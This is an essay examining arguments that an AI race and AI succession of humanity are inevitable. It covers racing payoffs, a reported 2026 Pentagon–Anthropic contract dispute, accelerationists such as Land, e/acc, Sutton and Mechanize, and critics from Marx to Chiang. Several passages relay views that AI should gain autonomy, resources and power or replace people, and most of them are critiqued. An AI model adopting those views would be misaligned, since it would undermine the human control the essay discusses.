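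Even if both governments are rushing, rushing may be a mistake. AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes between people who are racing and a situation in which racing is the best selfish move. In the table of payoffs for two AI developers, rushing gained a developer 1 point whatever the other did. Suppose the two players are states, and each state's own rushing adds some chance of a disaster in which both sides lose 20 points. Rushing then benefits a state only if that added chance is below 5%, because 5% of 20 is 1. If each side would lose 100 points, the limit is 1%. Two governments with the same interests could therefore disagree about whether to rush only because they estimate the danger differently.

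Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also makes the race dangerous, because a rival that is about to lose has a motive to attack first. They add that racing makes it more likely that people lose control of the AI, and that it could undermine liberal democracy in the country that wins. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to preventive war, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both powers have nuclear weapons. But they still expect a race to increase the risk that a crisis over Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made, ends in war.

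If knowledge spreads quickly, the prize may not last either. A piece in Lawfare argues that competition in military AI has no finish line and that rivals soon copy what the leader knows. This would reduce the penalty for being second and weaken any plan to build up a lead and use it to work on safety.

Believing there is a race can still help create one. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Wendt's theory predicts this kind of effect, in which each side learns what sort of opponent it has from the other's words.

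### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government penalised an American AI company for keeping limits on how its model could be used. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from a later court opinion, reports that in January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

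On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, President Trump and Hegseth also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. They banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

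Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again on 27 August, when she set aside one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute supported the government in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

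The federal appeals court in Washington took a view closer to Thayer's, and on 25 September it upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The court held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

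Because the rulings concern different laws, Anthropic's victory in California didn't cancel the exclusion that the Washington court upheld. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists the case as ongoing in November. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

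The dispute confirms that a constraint can hurt the company that insists on it. It also puts pressure on other suppliers. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A manager at a rival company who would like the same two prohibitions has seen how the Pentagon may respond. The pressure depends on the Pentagon having other suppliers. If every leading developer had insisted on the same terms, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or do without the best models. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they wrote in a personal capacity and couldn't commit their employers.

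Yet very little here resembles a law of nature. A named official chose the contract term, the deadline and the penalty. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports the argument that the government could have declined to buy a model that didn't meet its needs. Anthropic would then have lost one customer, a modest loss for a company whose revenue was growing fast. The next Secretary of War could make the same choice. If the full court reverses the September ruling, Anthropic will lose much less by keeping the two prohibitions, without any change in the company, its models or its rivals.

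## Who says the outcome is inevitable and welcomes it?

The Pentagon could have chosen other contract terms, but some writers think such choices make no lasting difference. Alexander and Hendrycks describe the force of competition because they want people to resist it. The philosopher Nick Land, the "effective accelerationists", the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the company Mechanize describe similar forces but advise people to accept them or speed them up.

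### Capital that grows in order to grow

Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes capitalism as a positive feedback loop, unlike a thermostat, which corrects a room's temperature whenever it drifts. Commerce pays for industry, industry makes more to sell, and each round feeds a bigger one. Land concludes that mankind is capitalism's "temporary host, not its master". He adds that the process keeps shortening the time people have to think, so by the time they agree to act, it is too late.

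Self-reinforcing growth can level off, though. If each dollar of output leads to another 50 cents, which leads to another 25, and so on, the total approaches two dollars. At 90 cents per dollar, it approaches ten dollars. Growth is unlimited only if each dollar leads to at least one more, and whether that happens depends on taxes, wages, laws and raw materials. Land mentions such "partial compensations" but never estimates their strength.

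That essay calls the process nihilistic, which isn't an endorsement. Land explained why he sides with it on his blog, later collected in the book *Xenosystems*. The LessWrong page *It's pretty annoying that the only positions with common currency are* includes a long review of the book that quotes his claim that "everything of value has been built in Hell". He means that natural selection produced intelligence by killing off nearly every other variant.

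Land also imagines that someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him much more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee. In Land's view, Gandhi must either take the pill or trust something more than intelligence to guide him to what is right, and those who refuse the pill don't survive. A commenter objects that Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what it would mean to lose his values. And even if those who refuse don't survive, Gandhi still has no reason to think his new values would be better.

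### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology and markets to develop as fast as possible. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writes under a pseudonym. Beff Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from work by another physicist, Jeremy England, on how matter behaves when energy flows through it. The argument runs roughly like this:

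1. Matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures useful energy and turns it into waste heat.
2. Life does this well, and copies itself, so physics favours life.
3. Intelligence helps living things to find more energy, and capitalism does the same for whole civilisations.
4. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along, even if intelligence leaves biology behind.

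*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* checks the first steps of Jezos's argument against England's paper. England's mathematics is correct, but it compares two possible future states of a system, and four things affect which is more likely: how much energy the system turns into waste heat on the way to each state, how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily it could revert, and how much the waste heat varies between the routes to it. Jezos builds on only the first.

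Life may not increase waste heat much. Sunlight that misses a tree warms the soil, and nearly all its energy ends up as heat either way. Mercury's radius is 0.38 times Earth's, so it presents about 14% as much area to the Sun, but each square metre gets roughly seven times as much sunlight. Lifeless Mercury therefore turns a similar amount of sunlight into heat as Earth does. The theory also doesn't cover the universe as a whole, because it assumes an outside source of energy.

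Jezos also cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. Jezos infers that regulation, which reduces variety, slows progress. But fitness here, as in the Price equation, is only a count of copies. In the earlier example without inspectors, average fitness rises from 1.02 to 1.16 over 20 rounds as lax agents become the majority, and Fisher's measure treats this as an improvement.

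The *Notes* also make a better argument, which doesn't rely on physics. They argue that an economy is too complicated for regulators to predict, so many separate experiments will find good uses for a new technology more reliably than one plan. This is a fair case against detailed central planning, but it also makes it harder to justify confidence about where acceleration leads, because Jezos can't predict the economy either.

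### Sutton's four steps

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains machines by trial and reward. At a University of Toronto event in 2023, as Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports, he argued that granting autonomy to advanced AI agents may one day be desirable and even necessary. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why AI will succeed humanity:

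1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

Patel accepts all four steps, and Sutton calls them "clear and sure to happen". They must be that certain for succession to be inevitable. If each step had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the argument would make succession only 66% likely.

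The first step is true today, but limiting a technology doesn't require agreement about how to run the world. States that agreed on very little still kept the number of nuclear powers down to nine. The fourth step fits the relation between humans and chimpanzees much better than relations among humans, since the cleverest people rarely hold the most power. Sutton would presumably say that the gap between people and superintelligent AI will be more like the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Even so, people decide which systems get computers and money at the start, so they partly determine how power passes to AI and how much.

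Sutton's conclusion also allows for two outcomes, succession by AI or by humans augmented with AI. Being resigned to a world without people is very different from being resigned to one where people have much better minds.

He gives several reasons to feel good about the change. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would be a triumph. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". He sees four great stages in the history of the universe, which run from dust to stars, planets, life and now designed entities. He says we can choose whether to regard AIs as humanity's offspring or as strangers.

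Patel answers that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand them the future. He adds that a Russian fed up with the tsar still had good reason to ask what change the Bolsheviks had in mind. He would treat AIs as good parents treat their children, trying to make them honest without planning their lives. Sutton doubts that people share universal values to teach, but he agrees that some futures would be bad and says that change should be voluntary. That last condition fits poorly with the rest of his argument, in which people have no power to refuse the change.

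### What simultaneous invention shows

Mechanize, the company that sponsored Decker's post, wants to automate all jobs. *The future of AI is already written*, by its founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), compares civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water's arrival at the bottom. On this view, AI that fully replaces workers is inevitable, and a company can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

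They have evidence that inventions don't depend on particular inventors. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that industry still uses to make aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such coincidences were normal in science, and that the discoveries needing explanation were those made only once.

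Whole civilisations converge as well. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their ancestors and his had been apart for more than 10,000 years. Yet Aztec and Spanish societies both had irrigation, cities on a grid, currency, tax officials and hereditary nobles under a monarch.

This is good evidence that people tend to find a useful technique once its prerequisites exist, though somewhat weaker than it looks, because the historical record contains few traces of useful techniques that nobody found. If every AI company but one closed tomorrow, somebody would probably rediscover most of what the others knew.

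The same examples show that convergence leaves open when a technology appears and whether people find much use for it. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia at least 2,000 years before it appeared in Mesoamerica, and for AI safety even a ten-year difference could matter a great deal. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures, but as far as archaeologists know, nobody there built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

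The telephone would have been invented without Bell, but the patent office decided who owned it. In Britain, the Post Office took over nearly the whole telephone network in 1912, while a private company dominated the American one. The two countries had very different rules for the same device. Most of the dispute about AI concerns rules of this kind, such as who may release a model and after what tests.

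Barnett and colleagues anticipate the objection that people have stopped technologies before. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think bans fail when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide. Britain couldn't stop its industrial machinery from spreading abroad in the early nineteenth century, and American controls on encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. But anyone could copy encryption software, whereas training a frontier model takes buildings full of chips. They also concede that "delaying or regulating" the use of a powerful technology may be possible, and most advocates of safety rules ask for no more than that.

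The claim about full automation goes further than this history. Barnett and colleagues compare a cleaner with a better vacuum to a robot that needs no cleaner. The cleaner can be in only one room, while a factory can build a thousand robots for a thousand rooms. That is a strong reason to expect robots where the work is easy to specify and few people care who does it. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people have steered technology before and could do so again by building AI that keeps humans involved, much as engineers developed renewable energy as an alternative to fossil fuels. By Mechanize's own account of nuclear power, success would depend on whether such AI is a close enough substitute for full automation, which nobody knows yet.

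Mechanize argues separately that full automation is desirable, because it would bring abundance, longer lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. This is a proper argument about benefits and harms that doesn't depend on inevitability, but it does depend on timing. Mechanize ends the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". If it can do good by bringing cures forward a year, then people can also delay automation, and a year's delay might do more good than harm if they used it to make the systems safer.

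### Hanson's fear of success

Robin Hanson worries that people might succeed in suppressing competition. In *The past and future of good and evil* he argues that the strongest selection has long come from harsh parts of life that people condemn. Predators evolved bigger brains than their prey. War did the most to drive cultural change among farmers, and capitalism has done the most since industrialisation.

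*Dangers of Competent Governance* adds that weak government may be a big reason the past was so competitive. Better government could let societies get by with less competition, and their cultures would then adapt less. Hanson is torn about this. His proposal, futarchy, would have people agree on measurable goals and let betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. He hoped stronger government of this kind could stop cultures from drifting into harmful habits, and he can't think of a more promising remedy. But he admits most societies might use it for something else, and in *Beware Competent World Govt* he warns that he had overlooked the most worrying scenario.

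Hanson has found a weakness in Alexander's Gardener. A world government would have no rivals to replace it, so a bad one could last a very long time.

Hanson's history, however, shows which activities caused the most change, not whether that change was an improvement. War spread gunpowder but also destroyed prosperous cities. Capitalism produced much of its wealth under courts and contracts that ruled out easier ways of getting rich, such as robbery. His warning therefore applies mainly to an authority that could end competition, and much less to a rule that requires every developer to pass the same test but lets them compete on everything else.

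### From "will win" to "ought to win"

Hendrycks accuses several prominent technologists of confusing evolution with progress. According to Max Tegmark, Google's co-founder Larry Page argued with Elon Musk that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has said that humans won't remain the crown of creation, "but that's okay", because they are part of a grander movement towards complexity. Hendrycks also includes Sutton, who expects superhuman AI to be "beyond good and bad".

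Hendrycks points out that evolution has often been bad for the creatures it produced. It gave people a readiness to distrust outsiders and an appetite for sugar and fat that harms them where food is plentiful. Animals have evolved claws against shells and toxins against antibodies over millions of years, often without ending up better off than their ancestors. AIs in similar arms races might suffer too, so even someone who cares only about AIs has reason to restrain natural selection among them.

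Hendrycks adds that haste makes no sense even for someone who wants AI to settle the universe. He estimates that slowing down would lose at worst a few galaxies for each year of delay. If the loss were four galaxies out of four billion, a year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk of ruining everything by more than one in a billion.

In *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk, Sutton moves from fact to value when he writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". That conclusion follows from the prediction only if people should embrace whatever is inevitable, which no evidence about AI can establish. The same premise would require people to embrace the death of the Sun. A commenter on Jezos's post imagines a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, on the grounds that the universe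 wants her body's nutrients back.

Inevitability does matter to ethics in one way, because nobody has a duty to prevent what can't be prevented. If AI were certain to replace people, resisting it would be pointless, and preparing for it might be wise. That would excuse people from resisting, but it wouldn't give them a reason to help. An appeal for help also suggests that the outcome isn't settled, because an inevitable outcome wouldn't depend on people's choices. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* notes that someone thrown out of an aeroplane doesn't usually get to choose whether to obey gravity.

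Land is harder to answer because he treats objections as symptoms of the human weakness that the process will remove. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani calls this the "conversion of inevitability into warrant". He argues that people can remake the environment that does the selecting, and that Land has therefore mistaken one local kind of selection, a crude market, for reality itself.

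Facts about evolution can still bear on what people should do. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) uses the evolutionary record to question whether general intelligence is as valuable as supporters of human-level AI assume. The paper anticipates the objection that this derives an "ought" from an "is", and replies that it is only testing a factual premise in their argument, which is legitimate.

Success can be evidence of merit if the selection process rewards merit. A browser that millions of people freely choose is probably decent. But in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, agents were charged for every token, and those that survived got nine out of ten sums wrong.

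## Do these arguments mistake human institutions for natural law?

Land and Sutton invite the charge of naturalisation, or mistaking human institutions for natural law, because they say openly that nature or the universe has decided the outcome. Critics bring the same charge against writers who dread that outcome, such as Alexander and Hendrycks. Socialists were already making it against some of Darwin's followers in the 1870s, and their versions are still among the clearest.

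### From England to nature and back

In his *Letter to Friedrich Engels, June 18, 1862*, Karl Marx finds it remarkable that Darwin has rediscovered "the society of England" in the wild, complete with competition, new markets and a division of labour. He is also amused that Darwin claims to apply Thomas Malthus's theory of population to plants and animals, because the theory, as Marx reads it, depends on people multiplying faster than the plants and animals they eat.

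Engels made a fuller argument in *Engels to Lavrov*, a November 1875 letter to the Russian socialist Pyotr Lavrov. He says people first apply Thomas Hobbes's war of every man against every man, the economists' theory of competition and Malthus's theory of population to living nature. They then transfer the same theories from nature back to history, and claim to have proved that these are "eternal laws of human society". Engels thinks this reasoning is too childish to need much refuting.

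Engels accepted evolution, though he regarded natural selection as a provisional account of it. He complained that the writers who now saw nothing but struggle in nature had stressed cooperation before Darwin published, when they said that plants supply animals with oxygen and food and animals supply plants with carbonic acid and manure. He thought both pictures were one-sided. He also argued that the struggle for existence among animals can't be applied to human society, because animals at most gather what they need, while people produce it, as farmers do when they raise more sheep.

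Darwin's theory of natural selection drew on a debate about the English poor, but that origin doesn't make it a worse theory. Applying it back to human institutions is a mistake only if the proof offered is that it holds in nature. Someone who shows that firms differ, keep their habits and grow at different rates has tested the theory on firms and doesn't need evidence from biology.

The rats on Alexander's island make art and form sects, so he had to put human society into the animals before he could draw a lesson about human society from them. But this circularity doesn't undermine his wider argument, because the rats are only an illustration. His fish farmers are people dealing with prices and filters, and the argument about them doesn't depend on the rats. Hendrycks is more open to the charge of circularity. He checks Lewontin's conditions on AI directly, which is fair, but his prediction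 that AI will be selfish relies heavily on what selection did to wild animals.

The usual example of the second stage is the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864. In *Social Statics* (1851), eight years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, Spencer opposed state poor relief because he thought it interfered with the natural removal of the unfit. He wrote that people who are not "sufficiently complete to live" die, "and it is best they should die". But he allowed private charity, hated militarism and expected evolution to make people more sympathetic to each other.

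He thought the state should protect property and enforce contracts, but he mistakenly didn't count this as interference and treated whatever followed as natural. The law and the police stop a hungry man from taking bread from a bakery. Poor relief modifies these state decisions by adding others, and it isn't obvious why only the added ones are artificial.

### Goats, dogs and leases

Karl Polanyi, a Hungarian-born social scientist, thought the habit of mistaking human institutions for natural law began with a story about goats. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he retells it from a 1786 pamphlet by Joseph Townsend, an English clergyman. Spaniards had left goats on an island off Chile, and English privateers were living off them, so the Spanish landed a pair of dogs. The dogs multiplied and ate the weaker goats, the stronger goats fled to the rocks, and the two species reached a balance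 without any government. Townsend concluded that hunger would discipline the poor better than any magistrate could, and that the laws providing for them should be abolished.

Polanyi adds that nobody has confirmed the dogs existed. One early visitor described cats. The goats lived on rocks that were hard to reach, while the beaches were full of fat seals, which would have been much easier for dogs to catch.

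Polanyi argues more broadly that the free market needed an enormous amount of government. Parliament passed complicated laws to enclose common land. In 1834 it rewrote the system of poor relief so that workers would depend on wages, and set up a central authority to supervise it. The later limits on markets, by contrast, were introduced piecemeal by people dealing with practical problems, without a grand theory. "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not," Polanyi writes. If he is right, people who call the market natural and regulation artificial have the history backwards.

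The economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2016), in *The Muddled Mystique of Karl Polanyi*, finds the book inspiring and muddled. He points out that Polanyi says a market system must run without outside interference, and also that officials must watch it constantly to keep it running. Polanyi's history is shaky too. He blames much of the misery on the Speenhamland system of 1795, which topped up low incomes, but even sympathetic scholars cite research showing that it wasn't widespread and generally didn't depress wages. Other historians find market economies long before the eighteenth century. Hodgson still accepts Polanyi's point about the state and strengthens it, arguing that states create modern markets through property and contract law, as well as regulating them.

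The political theorist Ellen Meiksins Wood made a more precise case. In *From Opportunity to Imperative* (1994), she notes that people describe the market as a place of free choice but also talk about market "forces". *The Agrarian Origins of Capitalism* (1998) explains where the force came from. People have traded for as long as there are records, but for most of history they didn't have to outcompete anyone to keep their livelihood. A French peasant in the seventeenth century usually possessed some land. Landlords and tax collectors took part of the crop, by force if necessary, but a neighbour who farmed better didn't threaten the peasant's livelihood.

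In England a few landlords owned an unusually large share of the land and let it to tenants. Many rents followed the market instead of custom, so farmers had to compete for leases. In an invented example, a good farmer grows 30 sacks of grain, needs 12 for the household, and can offer up to 18 in rent. A mediocre farmer with the same household needs grows 22 sacks and can offer up to 10. Both can stay if custom fixes the rent at 8 sacks, but the mediocre farmer loses the lease if the landlord takes the highest bid.

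Now suppose the good farmer keeps an old custom of letting the village poor gather leftover grain after the harvest, and gives up one sack by doing so. That farmer can offer at most 17 sacks in rent, while an equally good farmer who keeps the poor out can offer 18. Competition for leases therefore eliminates the custom, as the argument about constraints predicts. Under a fixed rent of 8 sacks, the same custom could have lasted indefinitely. Wood describes growing pressure between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries to end customary rights like this, which landlords and capitalist farmers saw as obstacles to "improvement".

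Of all the critics, Wood comes closest to providing what a charge of naturalisation requires. She identifies the rule that produced the result, and France shows what happened without it, although the comparison is imperfect because the two countries differed in other ways too. Proponents can also use part of her account. Even farmers with secure customary tenancies could be ruined if they sold in the same markets as farmers under pressure, because those farmers set the standard everyone had to meet. Wood also says that once the system exists it must keep expanding, "constantly imposing its imperatives on new territories", which is close to Alexander's view. She accepts that the compulsion is strong but doubts that it is ancient or universal.

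### Silicon Valley's strawberry fields

In 2017 Elon Musk described an AI, told to pick strawberries, that keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang says this AI does what every technology startup wishes it could do, which is to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. He argues that a superintelligence could just as well be a benevolent genie or a mathematician lost in abstract proofs, and that people in Silicon Valley imagine "no-holds-barred capitalism" because that is what they know.

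Chiang thinks the fear is sincere but misplaced. If it were a trick to distract people from what the companies are doing, he reasons, Mark Zuckerberg would have been issuing the loudest warnings, but he was rather complacent. Chiang argues that corporations are already machines that lack insight, meaning the ability to stop and consider whether what they are doing is a good idea. The people inside them have that ability, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

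Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on Slate Star Codex. He argued that the resemblance between capitalism and a dangerous AI doesn't make such an AI impossible, just as fusion power isn't impossible because fusion plants would resemble stars. He added that some Hollywood celebrities who warn about global warming have behaved badly, which has no bearing on the climate. He also thought Chiang had the history wrong, because the theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and the technology billionaires took it up later. Alexander attributed the resemblance to the fact that evolution relentlessly optimizes for offspring, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and a powerful AI would be another process that optimizes for one thing and ignores the rest.

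These are good replies to the idea that AI is harmless because it resembles capitalism. A commenter objects that Chiang's essay is really about capitalism and gives no reason to think AI is safe unless capitalism is safe, and Chiang believes it isn't. Chiang does offer one separate reason for calm, that the techniques behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero weren't useful for physical tasks, but he was describing the technology of 2017.

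Chiang and Alexander agree more than either seems to notice. A system in which people have good judgment but lose out by using it is a multipolar trap. Chiang's main remedy doesn't fit this diagnosis well, though. He asks companies to have a "wake-up call" and rethink how they practise capitalism, without abandoning it. If capitalism doesn't reward insight, the first company to do this will lose market share to those that don't. His other suggestion, regulation, doesn't have this problem. He has since put his view more carefully. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that most fears about technology, though not necessarily all, are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it.

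### Who is responsible?

In *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse* (2023), the sociologist Mark Carrigan quotes Tegmark's remark about AI companies on Lex Fridman's podcast that "Moloch is tricking us into doing it". Carrigan thinks Tegmark uses the name in two ways. Sometimes it is a synonym for competition between capitalist firms, for which political economy and even ordinary economics already have good terms. At other times Tegmark seems to treat Moloch as a real force that explains away people's destructive motives. Carrigan finds this very odd in someone so committed to rationality.

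One way to test a sentence about Moloch is to replace the name with a mechanism. "Moloch is tricking us" might become "each company expects investors to leave if it pauses". Unlike the original, that version raises questions somebody could answer, such as whether investors really would leave, and whether a law that made every company pause would keep them. If nobody can supply a mechanism, the sentence expresses only pessimism.

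Alexander at least said that his personification was a device. Tegmark's proposal was more careful than his language. In the open letter he helped to organise, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the signatories called for a six-month pause in training that would be "public and verifiable" and cover every key developer. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. Under those terms no laboratory would have to pause while its rivals continued, which is the worst outcome for a player in the prisoner's dilemma.

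The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on language models, and four of that paper's authors (Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell) objected within days. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The four denied that the race was preordained and called it a set of decisions driven by profit. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's narrative benefited the supporters of the institute behind it.

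The race does consist of decisions, and that matters to courts and regulators, who need someone to hold accountable. But this doesn't show that there is no trap. In Alexander's lake example, every polluter decides to switch off a filter, and each decision makes sense given the others. The statement and the letter both called for regulation. They disagreed about which harms to address first, and only the statement treated that as a disagreement about who is to blame.

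Joanna Bryson, who researches AI ethics, dislikes applying biological metaphors to systems that people engineer. In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), she argues that "the fact and power of our engineering" brings a different kind of responsibility from any that people have towards true evolution. She thinks this applies even to effects on human genes, because people who know that building AI is changing which genes spread are doing something closer to engineering than to evolving.

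This bears on the title *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which doesn't mention developers. But we can explain an outcome by selection and still hold someone responsible for it. When a hospital overuses antibiotics, biological natural selection produces resistant bacteria, and the hospital is still to blame because it should have predicted this from the theory of selection. Bryson's warning applies to writers who explain an outcome by selection and don't address who is responsible. Hendrycks isn't one of them, since he spends much of his paper on what developers and governments should do, though a reader who saw only the title or the slides could easily miss that.

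### Would other owners race less?

In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders try to sort AI's problems into two kinds. They count mixing up facts and falling for stupid tricks as problems of technology. They count who benefits from AI, who pays for its energy and whose work it takes as problems of incentives. Their example is an AI assistant for a doctor. The same software could give the doctor more time with each patient, or managers could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors.

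They also have a working example of different incentives in Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built on existing public computers running on hydropower, using only data they had confirmed was licensed for the purpose. Nobody needs it to make a profit. Apertus shows that people can build a language model under constraints that the big companies say they can't accept. It is weaker evidence that such a model could compete with theirs, because Apertus has public funding and doesn't have to win customers to survive.

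The two categories also overlap. Schneier and Sanders class flattery as a technological problem but explain it by saying that developers choose to train models that please their users. A commenter raises the opposite difficulty, that some abilities, such as finding ways into other people's computers, are dangerous regardless of who owns the model or what their motives are.

Proponents have a stronger reply to those who blame capitalism, which is that these traps also occur without it. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, and by the mid-1980s it had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads, more than the United States. It was not only arming against capitalist rivals, since in 1969 it fought a border conflict with China, another communist state with nuclear weapons, and the two went on arming against each other for years.

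Soviet whaling is an even bigger problem for the critics. Between the late 1940s and the 1970s, Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 whales that they concealed from the International Whaling Commission. Much of the catch went to waste. Planners set production targets, crews earned bonuses for beating them, and success brought a higher target the next year. Long before that, the Polynesian settlers of New Zealand hunted the moa, giant flightless birds, to extinction within about two centuries. They did so without market pressure, though nobody knows whether they saw what was happening and couldn't stop, or didn't notice.

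So Alexander was right that capitalism is only part of the problem, although, as Wood shows, it traps far more people far more of the time than peasant farming did. The whalers' case doesn't refute the broader claim that institutions are the cause, because the whalers were responding to a bonus scheme that a ministry had designed.

### Contingent and stubborn

Another reply grants that people made the arrangement but denies that this helps much. The political theorist Langdon Winner would partly agree. He warned that the freedom to choose mostly disappears once people have put money, machinery and habit into a decision. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick retells Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at a public university in California developed in the 1950s. Only growers with plenty of capital could afford the machine. The number of growers fell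 from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs were lost. To a small grower this must have looked like natural selection, yet it began with a research project that the university could have designed differently.

Foot-binding in China lasted for about a thousand years, although it crippled the daughters of the families that practised it. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Gerry Mackie, 1996) explains it as a trap, in which a family that stopped alone would have a daughter nobody wanted to marry. Around 1900, reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise meant that members' daughters would have men to marry. In one rural district south of Beijing, nearly every girl born before 1890 had bound feet, and by 1919 the practice had stopped.

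Alexander and Boeree hope that naming traps will have this effect, and Mackie's account suggests how it could. People have to see that their neighbours are stuck too, and then they need a promise that takes effect for many of them at once. But the evidence for Mackie's explanation is disputed. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed elderly women across rural China for *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) and concluded that binding kept young girls sitting still at spinning and other handwork. Once factory yarn and cloth made that work nearly worthless, families had less reason to bind their daughters' feet. If Bossen and Gates are right, foot-binding ended more because incentives changed than because people recognised the trap.

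### Does the story fulfil itself?

The most serious form of the charge is that describing a race as inevitable leads people to join it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities, says that executives talk as if technology were "a natural force rather than a human choice". In his account, investors then put in money because human-level AI seems near, researchers join the companies because they think the future is happening there, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. Researchers who might have worked on something else end up making larger language models. This is plausible, but O'Sullivan doesn't test it, and the money and researchers would probably have come even if the models had merely been useful.

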